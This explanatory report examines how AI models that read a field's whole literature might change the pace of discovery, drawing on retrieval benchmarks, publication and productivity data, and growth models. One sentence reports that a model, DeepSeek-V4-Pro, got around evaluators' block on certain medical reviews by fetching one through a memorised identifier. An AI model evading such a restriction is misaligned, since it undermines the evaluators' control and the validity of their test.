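# Forecasting scientific progress when AI models can read a field's whole literature

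## What it means for a model to read a whole field

Whole-literature reading is the ability of an AI model to draw on nearly all the published papers in a scientific field, which no scientist can do. Forecasters usually estimate how fast a field will make discoveries by extending its past record. The people who made that record had each read a small fraction of the field's papers, so a model that has read nearly all of them might change the rate of discovery.

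In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the head of the AI company Anthropic why models that had "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized" had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a cure in that connection. Amodei had no real answer, and by 2025 Patel had still heard no good one, according to *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

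The premise of Patel's question no longer holds. According to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, by October 2026 OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven celebrated problems in mathematics, and had published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day, while Anthropic had announced a possible successor to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The remaining question is how much faster a field should move because a model has read all of it.

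Some people expect models that can read a whole field to speed up science a great deal. *Automating the practice of science* argues that a person can cover perhaps a few hundred articles in a review, whereas a model might cover thousands or millions, in many languages. Others expect little gain, because discoveries depend mostly on experiments, data and judgement, which reading doesn't supply.

Far more papers are published than a person can read. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, holds over 36 million articles and gains more than a million a year, according to *Beyond text*. Eliot Cowan, who runs the startup Autoscience, told Semafor that reading ten papers a week is very hard for a person. At that pace a biologist would read about 520 a year, or about one in every 1,900 that PubMed adds. In a systematic review, the formal kind of literature review that medicine relies on, two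 or three researchers screen tens of thousands of titles and abstracts, and the whole process typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. Academics at Oxford and Imperial College London think AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, with people still checking the output, according to Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026). Forecasters can't assume that faster reviews would speed up discovery by the same factor.

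### Training, search and context

A model can "read" a paper in three ways, and they differ in what survives the reading.

During training, a developer runs a very large body of text, including scientific papers, through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. The model keeps a compressed trace of the papers. It retains facts and associations that many papers repeat, and it can combine them across fields without being told what to look up. Patel's question is about this kind of reading. The model retains exact figures, sources and little-cited papers poorly, and it learns nothing from work that appeared after its knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end). OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o invented citations 78–90% of the time when it had to work from memory.

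The loss is uneven, though. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) blocked models from finding certain medical reviews on the web. They found that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the block by using an identifier it had memorised in training to fetch a review.

With search, the model queries a database while it works and writes its answer from the passages it retrieves. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. This method keeps the source of each claim and can use papers published after the model was trained. But it misses anything the queries don't return, and the model seldom sees the whole paper, so it lacks the context around each passage.

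**Context.** A user or a program can also place whole papers in the model's context, the text it can read directly as it works. Every word, table and figure is then available. A context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) holds only about a hundred papers of 10,000 tokens each, which may cover a narrow topic but never a field. The model retains nothing after the session ends unless someone saves notes.

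Strong systems combine all three. A model uses what it learned in training to decide what to search for, then loads the promising papers into its context.

### OpenScholar

The best-documented example of search is OpenScholar, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington built to answer scientific questions. Its database holds 45 million open-access (free to read) papers. Polityka's *AI tworzy przeglądy specjalistycznej literatury lepiej niż naukowcy. I zawstydza komercyjne giganty* describes how it works. The developers split the papers into 236 million short passages. For each question, the system searches the passages, narrows the results and drafts an answer with references. It then reviews the draft, searches again to fill any gaps, and checks that each claim that needs support has a source.

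Akari Asai and colleagues published OpenScholar in *Nature* in February 2026, and the librarian Gary Price (2026) reprinted their abstract in *Journal Article*. On questions that required several papers to answer, the small version of OpenScholar beat GPT-4o by 6.1% in correctness, and its citations were as accurate as those of human experts. When experts chose between machine answers and answers written by other experts, they preferred the small OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time, those of a version running on GPT-4o 70% of the time, and those of GPT-4o alone 32% of the time. Because the last two used the same underlying model, the difference between 32% and 70% is a fair measure of what search adds to the model's memory.

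The result calls for caution because the human answers came from doctoral students and postdocs, and the readers seem to have rewarded breadth. Polityka attributes the result mainly to the machine's wider and deeper coverage. OpenScholar's developers also concede that it does not always retrieve the most relevant or representative papers.

A model's answers depend heavily on the database it searches. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a newer search layer for the life sciences, tested on OpenScholar's benchmark. With the same answering model, replacing a keyword index of OpenScholar's papers with the new layer raised scores by 6.8 points in biomedicine and 10.9 in neuroscience.

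### How well the 2026 systems read

The newest models now do better than people at some of the work of reading a single paper carefully. Two Harvard researchers matched 134 paid human reviews of draft papers with AI reviews, and three former journal editors who judged ten randomly chosen pairs preferred the AI review in 87% of cases, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors that researchers had planted in reports of clinical trials, while human reviewers in 2008 had found 27% of them, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* The human figure is probably too low, since nobody had asked those reviewers to list every error and many may have stopped at the first fatal one.

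Models have also begun to read figures, which can contain results that the text leaves out. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that draws on more than 150 million papers and patents and can look at their images. Its example is the paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers widely credited one component for AlphaFold2's success, but a figure in the paper shows that removing it reduced accuracy only slightly, which the text doesn't mention.

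Finding the right paper is harder for models than reading it. Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, a set of tests built on everyday research tasks, compares the two for models from around the start of 2026. The best score on tables was 0.70 when a model had to find the table itself and 0.95 when it was given an image of the table. For figures, the scores were 0.43 and 0.66. Questions on supplementary files, where authors put much of their detail, reached only 0.37.

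*AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder search test over three million papers. Some questions describe one obscure paper through minor details of its method, and others ask for every paper that meets a list of conditions. The best model named the single paper 9.39% of the time. On the complete lists, the best score was 9.31%, which measures the overlap between the model's list and the true one. The questions are designed to defeat shortcuts, so these scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary searches, and stronger models have come out since April. The results do show that a model can have access to three million papers and still be some way from knowing what is in them.

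The next step up, and the closest to reading a field, is gathering the papers on a question and judging what they jointly establish. Catherine McGuire (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested six AI tools against a published review of 102 articles on a European weather pattern, the Spanish plume. Three of the tools received all 102 papers. They correctly identified the 18 that discuss the plume at length, but also put 40% to 79% of the 84 that mention it only in passing in the same class. Two specialists who read the resulting syntheses blind found them largely accurate but short on insight, with some unsupported claims and an exaggerated sense of consensus.

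Jung and colleagues tested the same skill on about 9,200 questions from Cochrane, the organisation whose systematic reviews set the standard in medicine. They scored each machine-written conclusion on how many of its facts the Cochrane review supported and how many of the review's facts it covered. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research from 2025, reached a combined score of 0.337 out of 1 when it could not look up the review itself. The measure is rough, since two doctors who labelled the same facts agreed on only 69% of them when judging support. Even so, the weakness matches McGuire's result and the trend on Ai2's own tests. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) compared that spring's new models with those of the previous August and found large gains in coding and in complete research projects, but only moderate gains in understanding literature.

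### What the papers leave out

A perfect reader of every paper would still lack much of what people in a field know. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) separates knowledge that nobody can recover from knowledge that is hard to reach. The distinction matters to a forecaster because better access can help recover only the second kind.

Paywalls, foreign languages and poor indexing are among the gaps that can be closed. OpenScholar covers only open-access papers. The publisher Elsevier's rival tool has more than 20 million full texts, but only abstracts and citations for another 100 million or so records, according to R&D World's *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with writing coach and Claim Radar*. McGuire reports that access to a university library raised the number of relevant articles found by one AI agent, Codex, from 42 to 82 out of 102, and by another, Claude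 Code, from 15 to 79. Models read many languages, so lack of translation should become less of a barrier over time, provided that the papers are in the database.

Other things never reach print. Journals rarely publish failed experiments, so a model that proposes a promising combination cannot tell whether other laboratories have already tried it. Companies keep their results private. Raw data mostly stay on the disks of the people who collected them, and papers report only a small selection. Scientists also pass on craft knowledge at the bench, and textbooks often contain none of it. Amodei, talking with Patel about what a biological attack would require, described knowing that one kind of failure in a protocol means the temperature was too low, while another means the mixture needed more of some reagent. The published literature also includes findings that other laboratories cannot reproduce.

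*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the startup Gamow Labs, gives some idea of how much these gaps matter. It took 20 decisions from the private records of working laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them for the next experiment. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. The sample is small, and the answer key is what each laboratory actually did, which may not have been the best choice. Still, the agents' failure to use facts they had is a small example of Patel's puzzle.

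### One-off gain, lasting gain, no gain

Suppose a field's starting rate, without AI, is g discoveries a year, so it makes gt discoveries in t years. A model that can read the field's whole literature could change that total in three ways.

Reading a whole field could let models find answers that are already in print but unnoticed because the pieces sit in separate papers. This gain would happen only once. If there are B such discoveries and models find them with time constant τ, the total number of discoveries after time t is gt + B(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where g is the usual rate of discovery. The rate jumps at first, then falls back toward g as the unnoticed answers run out.

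Alternatively, reading could make every year's research more productive by helping scientists avoid repeating old work and choose better problems. This multiplies the rate by some factor m, so the total becomes mgt and the distance from the old path keeps growing. The roughly tenfold acceleration that Amodei later forecast for biology is of this kind.

Reading could also change nothing if another step, such as clinical trials, already limits the pace. Good hypotheses would then pile up before that step, and the total would stay at gt.

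The table gives the totals for a field that starts at 100 discoveries a year. The one-off case assumes a stock of 300 and a τ of two years, and the lasting case assumes a rate 20% higher. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Years elapsed | No gain | One-off gain | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 218 | 120 |
| 5 | 500 | 775 | 600 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 3,300 | 3,600 |

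In the first year the one-off gain looks far more impressive, and the modest lasting gain overtakes it only after year 15. A forecaster who saw the rate double in one year and extended the line would be badly wrong if the cause were a backlog. OpenAI's 300 solutions in a day pose exactly this problem, since a burst of that sort could be the emptying of a store or the first day of a faster regime. (It also owed a good deal to reasoning, so reading cannot take all the credit.)

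A field can have both a one-off gain and a lasting one. Some new papers will complete a connection with an old one, so the stock of connections to find refills. If new papers create 10 such connections a year and models find them promptly, a one-off gain of 300 is followed by a lasting gain of 10 a year, or 10% of the starting rate in the example.

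## Choosing a measure of progress and a starting rate

The example above gave a field 100 discoveries a year, but no real field keeps such a count. A forecaster has to count something else, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice because the possible measures have grown at very different rates. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) puts the world's output of scientific articles at roughly 1.92 million in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, a rise of 6.6% a year. US total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grows by about 1.5% a year. The number of new drugs that the US regulator approves each year showed very little trend between 1970 and 2015.

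### Papers

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that the numbers of journals and papers had grown exponentially for about three centuries, doubling about every 10 to 15 years. He knew that this growth had to slow, because otherwise there would soon be more scientists than people. It hasn't slowed much yet. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz estimated in 2021 that publications in the modern period grow by about 5% a year and so double every 14 years. Price thought that knowledge grew more slowly than the number of papers. He estimated that the number of good scientists rises only as the square root of the total, so a field that doubles its number of scientists in 14 years would take 28 years to double its number of good ones.

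Paper counts measure how much research people finish and write up, and new counts are available every month. But language models have made the writing easier. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect on output in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They flagged likely AI use by comparing the wording of each abstract with that of human-written abstracts and GPT-3.5 rewrites. They dated each author's adoption of AI to their first flagged abstract, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. After adoption, output rose by 36% on arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on the biology server bioRxiv, and by 60% on the social science server SSRN.

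Part of that rise comes from the dating rule. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) pointed out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that an author who posts five papers in a month is more likely to trigger the detector than an author who posts one. The first flagged month therefore tends to be a busy one. The month before it contains no flagged paper by definition, so it tends to have fewer papers, and comparing the two months shows a rise even if AI does nothing. In the simplest version of their model, the false rise in log output is −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that the detector flags any one paper. At p = 0.3 the rise is 0.36, or 43% more papers. When they replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", the average rise was 0.37, compared with 0.36 for a real AI detector.

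In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and his co-authors accepted the flaw but rejected the conclusion. They flagged papers at random at the detector's actual rate of 14.7% and still found a gain of about 13% that the flaw couldn't explain. The same people's output rose by 17% to 25% between the first halves of 2022 and 2024, though this includes any general increase in posting. Their most cautious design, which counted future adopters in the control group, found a gain of 7%. None of these is a causal estimate, since early adopters may have been speeding up anyway. For the models of 2023 and early 2024, a forecaster would do better to allow for a gain between 7% and 25% than to use the original figures.

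ArXiv's mathematics list gained 47,127 entries from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Nee and colleagues built a weighted mix of 18 other subject lists whose growth had matched that of mathematics since 2018. The mix predicted 42,113 entries. The actual count was 11.9% higher, whereas in each of the four previous years it had been within 2% of the prediction. The share of mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March to 14% in August, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The 11.9% probably understates AI's part in the increase, because the comparison fields use AI too and the method doesn't count any boost that they share with mathematics.

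It is unclear whether the extra papers contain more new mathematics. Prolific authors account for part of the surge, as the share of authors with at least five submissions rose from 2.45% to 3.80%. Good prose no longer helps readers judge the papers. Kusumegi's group found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for human-written manuscripts but a lower chance for AI-assisted ones. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and topics continued past 2022 with few detectable breaks. Their data end before the surge in mathematics, and they measure how people write rather than what they discover.

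### Problems, drugs, yields and productivity

A solved problem is closer to a discovery, because somebody posed it beforehand and experts or a proof checker can confirm the answer. But the number solved depends on which problems are listed as open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the public list of these problems, explained that he marks a problem open when he knows of no solution, and that the model had found solutions in old papers, which was useful but not new mathematics. Models have since solved many problems that really were open, including OpenAI's 300 in a day. Such totals count a neglected question the same as one that experts failed to solve for a century, and hardly any field has a yearly record from before AI to compare them with.

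Drug approvals are harder to inflate because the regulator requires clinical trials. The usual measure counts new molecular entities, drugs whose active ingredient the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved before. It counts the tenth drug of a familiar type the same as the first of a new type, and only two or three a year become commercial successes. AI can easily inflate counts from earlier stages of development, such as candidate molecules, patents and announced drug programmes, which companies like to quote.

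Many fields have their own measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the bushels of corn on an acre. These come closest to measuring what the field is for, but they can also rise for reasons unrelated to new knowledge. A farmer who lets an AI system time the irrigation gets a better harvest from the same plant science, and the AI boom has brought a lot of money into chip research, which would raise transistor density even if no engineer used an AI model.

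Total factor productivity reflects progress in every field, including those nobody thought to measure, so a change in any single field barely affects it. Economists calculate it as a residual, so it also rises when workers and capital move to better-run firms. If offices use AI to process the same invoices with fewer clerks, productivity rises even if no one has made a scientific discovery.

### Falling research productivity

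All these measures describe output and ignore the research effort behind it. Research productivity accounts for both by dividing a field's progress by its research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) made the standard estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They used the growth rate of a measure as the flow of new ideas. For effort, they divided research spending by the average pay of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

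Bloom and colleagues' leading case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or 35% growth a year. The growth rate held steady from 1971 to 2014 while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. With narrower or broader definitions of chip research, the fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold. They kept the 18-fold figure in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. The table shows some of the 2017 results.

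| Measure | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yield (seed research) | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Wheat yield (seed research) | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | 6.8 |
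| Cotton yield (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | n/a |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold | n/a |

For breast cancer, the researchers measured effort by counting published papers on clinical trials. Because papers count as an input in this measure, a large increase in AI-written papers would lower measured research productivity even if patients did better.

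The exponent β comes from an idea production function, an equation that gives the flow of new ideas from the number of researchers and the stock of existing knowledge. Theirs is

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is the level of the measure, S is research effort and α is a constant. Each time A doubles, research productivity falls by a factor of 2^β. With β at 3.4, the value for the whole economy, that means about 11. For chips, at 0.2, it is only about 1.15, but the count doubled some 21 times, and 1.15 multiplied by itself 21 times gives roughly the 18-fold fall. Chips are therefore the easiest case in the table apart from cotton, and their productivity fell so far because people pushed them so far.

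This matters for a starting rate because productivity can grow steadily only if research effort grows β times as fast. Somebody who extends US productivity growth at 1.5% a year is also assuming that research effort will keep growing by about 5% a year. If effort stayed constant instead, the equation implies that a growth rate g₀ would shrink to g₀/(1 + βg₀t) after t years. With β at 3.4, growth of 1.5% would fall to about 1% in ten years and 0.75% in twenty.

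### Disputes over the slowdown

Some economists reject the premise that a constant percentage growth rate represents a constant flow of ideas. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips are now some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) say they would have objected much less to a paper with that title. The objection is decisive for chips, since transistors added per researcher have gone up enormously. It matters little for corn, because yields only about doubled, so counting bushels instead of percentages would turn a 52-fold fall in research productivity into a fall of about 26-fold.

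Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, locate the problem after ideas are produced. They tracked patents at US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen, while firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, had declined. If they are right, a model that has read a field's whole literature could add many ideas but barely raise productivity. Patents are an uncertain proxy for ideas, though, because firms also file them to block rivals, and AI can draft them easily.

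A decline in researchers' average ability may explain part of the measured fall in research productivity. The share of the US labour force in research has tripled since the 1960s, and Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this growth must have drawn in less able people. They inferred ability from pay. Researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that those on the margin of leaving are less able than average. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mostly because far more people went to college. Dividing research spending by graduate pay misses this decline because the quality of graduates fell too. A later version of the paper, with data to 2021, concludes that the true fall in research productivity is half of what earlier work reported.

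The distinction affects long-run forecasts because average ability stops falling once research stops expanding, but easy ideas keep running out. Standard models predict 1.85 times as much long-run growth once the talent effect is taken out. Applying the same correction to the exponent of 3.4 for the whole economy would lower it to roughly 1.8.

Citations offer another way to look for a slowdown. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. Their index is based on later works that cite a paper or its sources. The score is the number of these works that cite only the paper, minus the number that cite both, divided by the total. A score of 1 means that the paper displaced its sources, and −1 means that it consolidated them. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

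Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that missing data cause most of the decline. If a database has no references for a paper, no later paper is counted as citing both it and its sources, so it gets the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common in old records. Park, Leahey and Funk answered that a significant decline remains after they remove these papers. AI may also affect the index, because longer reference lists lower it. Bekkerman and colleagues found that reference lists are growing fastest in the health and life sciences, where they suspect that researchers have begun to use language models for literature reviews. The index is too sensitive to missing data and the length of reference lists to supply a starting rate.

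In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans published a study of 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that in fields that publish more papers each year, the most-cited papers keep their places for longer and new papers have less chance of joining them. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known work. If so, AI could slow a field down by greatly increasing the number of papers. Models that read the whole literature might relieve the overload, but the citation data don't show which effect would be larger.

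### Simultaneous discovery

None of this measures the delay between a discovery becoming possible and someone making it, which is what whole-literature reading might change. The best evidence on that delay comes from discoveries that several people made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including the calculus, natural selection and the telephone, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. Robert Merton, who studied 264 such cases, argued in 1961 that they are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries look solitary only because other people drop their work when they see the result in print. On this view, a discovery is made once its ingredients exist, and it matters little who makes it.

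Price used Merton's cases to estimate how many discoveries researchers miss. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. By chance, two men would reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. These numbers are close to Merton's count of 179 double discoveries, 51 triple and 17 quadruple. By the same calculation, nobody would touch 368 apples, or about 37%. Price's model assumes that every discovery is equally easy and equally popular, which is plainly false, so this figure is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason to think that a field leaves many ripe discoveries unmade at any time.

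Reading the literature can speed up a discovery only if the last missing ingredient has already been published. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists ignored them until several rediscovered them in 1900. A machine that read everything might have eliminated much of that 34-year delay. But reading could not have supplied the telescope, which was the missing ingredient for studying sunspots. Four astronomers in different countries studied them through telescopes around 1611, about three years after the instrument appeared.

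The length of the wait also helps in estimating the size of the gain. If 100 discoveries become possible each year and each waits ten years on average, about 1,000 are waiting at any moment. Cutting the average wait to seven years would release 300 of them, the same one-off gain as in the earlier example. The gain would last only where discoveries are used to make further discoveries, because a shorter wait would then speed up each round.

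### A procedure for choosing

1. Pick an outcome that somebody other than the authors has to confirm, such as a regulator, a proof checker or a field trial, and write down whose count will settle the forecast.
2. Follow a quicker measure, such as papers, beside it. If the quick one rises and the confirmed one doesn't, assume inflation until enough time has passed for results to come through.
3. Take the starting rate from years before AI could have moved the series. For papers that means stopping at the end of 2022. Make the window long, because the end date can change the answer: research productivity in drugs had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but only 5-fold by 2014.
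4. Write down how fast research effort grew in those years, and lower the rate if effort will grow more slowly from now on.
5. Where experts dispute a number, carry both values. For the economy-wide exponent that means about 1.8 and 3.4.
6. Take a sample of the field's recent discoveries and date the last ingredient that each one needed. Note how often that ingredient was a publication and how often it was an instrument, a dataset or a trial.

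New drug approvals are a good measure of progress. The FDA's drug centre approved between 37 and 59 new drugs a year from 2018 to 2024, about 50 on average, and language models can have contributed little to any of them. A starting rate of 50 a year is therefore reasonable if companies keep spending more on research; their research effort grew by 6% a year between 1970 and 2015. Approvals also vary a lot from year to year. If AI raised the underlying rate by 20%, to 60 a year, a typical year would have only one more approval than 2018 did, and a forecaster would need about five years of counts to rule out luck. Since a drug usually takes around a decade to get from the laboratory to approval, those five years would probably not begin before the mid-2030s.

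## How access to knowledge enters economists' models of discovery

A starting rate such as 50 new drugs a year describes the past, so a forecaster can't use it to predict what would happen if researchers could suddenly use far more of their field's literature. That prediction requires a model of where discoveries come from, and economists who study growth have written several. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) included a separate parameter for access to knowledge, with AI search tools in mind. They built on the older ideas that knowledge becomes a burden as it accumulates and that new ideas are combinations of old ones.

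### The idea production function

Bloom and colleagues' equation is a version of one that Paul Romer proposed in 1990 and Charles Jones revised in 1995:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of existing ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 0.75, because some researchers find the same things.

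The exponent φ sets how much the existing stock of knowledge helps or hinders new work. If φ is 0, a physicist today would have new ideas at the same rate as a physicist a century ago. If it is 0.5, a fourfold increase in the stock doubles each researcher's output. A negative φ means that past discoveries make the next ones harder, which economists call fishing out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the stock, g = δ × L^λ × A^(φ−1). The growing number of researchers pushes g up, and when φ is below 1 the growing stock pulls it down. The two forces balance when λn = (1 − φ)g, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. The long-run growth rate is therefore

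g = λn/(1 − φ)

With λ at 0.75, φ at 0.5 and the number of researchers growing at a rate n of 1% a year, the growth rate λn/(1 − φ) is 1.5% a year. In the long run, n can't exceed population growth, or everyone would end up in research. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so in this model each idea raises everybody's income. Charles Jones explains that growth in income per person therefore depends on growth in the number of researchers, and ultimately on population growth.

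Romer had set φ at 1, which makes growth speed up whenever the number of researchers rises. Jones put φ below 1 because the number of researchers rose enormously in the twentieth century and growth didn't speed up.

The formula describes a long-run path that an economy may be far from reaching. Education levels and the share of people in research have both been rising for decades, and neither can rise forever. Charles Jones (2002) therefore argues in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that the US economy is far from its long-run path.

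From here on, b denotes the exponent that Bloom and colleagues call β, because β means something else in the model below. If λ is 1, b equals 1 − φ, so their estimate of 3.4 for the whole economy implies that φ is −2.4, and their estimate of 0.2 for computer chips implies that φ is 0.8.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), proposed one reason a larger stock of knowledge might slow researchers down. People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate. As the stock grows, each generation must either study longer or master a smaller part of it, and specialists need colleagues who know the rest. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico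 Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technical categories he examined. He found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors through a public-records website, and the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he counted how often solo inventors switched technical fields between consecutive patents. These switches became steadily rarer, which he interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade.

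Jones also compared fields, measuring a field's depth by how many earlier patents each new one cited, directly or through other patents. Deeper fields had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors in nearly every field were about 29 when they got their first patent. Jones explains this by career choice. If a field required much more study for the same reward, people would avoid it until the lack of competition raised the reward. People therefore study for about as long in any field, but learn a narrower part of a deeper one.

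The age figures are the weakest part of the evidence. They cover about 7.5% of US inventors, mostly people who had at some point filed a patent outside a company. Teams could also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication. Jones's best argument is that people were studying for longer and still ending up more specialized, which is hard to explain unless there was more to learn before reaching the frontier.

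His later work adds two more signs. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that innovators are productive for a shrinking part of their lives. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he described a study which found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their papers and patents have. This drop in impact was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

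The burden of knowledge exists because people cannot transfer what they know directly to others, so each new researcher has to learn it. A company that has trained a model on a field's papers can copy it as often as it likes, and the copies don't have to learn the material again. Jones accepts much of this. He said in the talk that AI models have "read everything" and so have far more ingredients to combine than any person, though he thinks choosing a direction is usually only the start of a research project.

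In his growth formula, the burden of knowledge and fishing out add together and lower long-run growth in the same way. A better reader could relieve only the burden, and we can't tell from growth figures alone how much of the slowdown the burden causes.

### Recombination

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses varieties. The number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. If any number of ideas can be combined, a hundred ideas make about 10^30 combinations, more than anyone could ever examine.

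Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn abundant potential ideas into usable ones. Most combinations of ideas are useless, which Charles Jones illustrates with a question the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked about the number of possible combinations, "how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" In a later paper, Jones treats ideas as recipes and keeps Weitzman's limit. The possible recipes are effectively infinite, and progress depends on how many of them people can process.

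An AI model that can read a field's whole literature gives a researcher more ideas to combine. On Weitzman's view, that alone does little, because ideas to combine were never scarce. To make much difference, the model would have to help pick out the promising combinations or test them.

### From reachable ideas to discoveries

Agrawal and colleagues put the burden of knowledge and Weitzman's combinations into one equation, which they build in four steps.

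**Reach.** One researcher can use A^φ ideas from a stock of A, with φ between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.5, that is 10 ideas out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000. As the stock grows, the researcher can use more ideas but a smaller share of them, in this case 1% instead of 10%. This falling share is the burden of knowledge. Here φ covers both what a researcher knows and what they can look up, so a better search engine raises it.

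Each of the A^φ reachable ideas can be in or out of a combination, so the number of possible combinations is Z = 2^(A^φ). This count includes single ideas and the empty set, which hardly matter when Z is large.

Many combinations are worthless, and people have already found many of the good ones, so each researcher makes β(Z^θ − 1)/θ discoveries per period from Z combinations. β scales the number of discoveries, and θ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast that number increases with the number of combinations. At θ = 1, ten times as many combinations give about ten times as many discoveries, and at lower values of θ they give fewer.

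**Duplication.** With L researchers, some of whom repeat each other's work, the total is

new ideas per year = β × L^λ × [(2^(A^φ))^θ − 1]/θ

When θ is close to zero, Z^θ is close to 1 + θ ln Z, so (Z^θ − 1)/θ approaches ln Z, which equals ln(2) × A^φ. The right side of the equation becomes β ln(2) L^λ A^φ, which is the Romer and Jones function with δ = β ln(2).

In that limit, one more reachable idea doubles the number of combinations but adds only a fixed amount to discoveries. Agrawal and colleagues model a researcher who starts from a combination that works and swaps one ingredient at a time, so the number of swaps to try grows only in proportion to the number of ingredients. Better prediction lets the researcher search further from the starting point, which the model represents as a higher θ.

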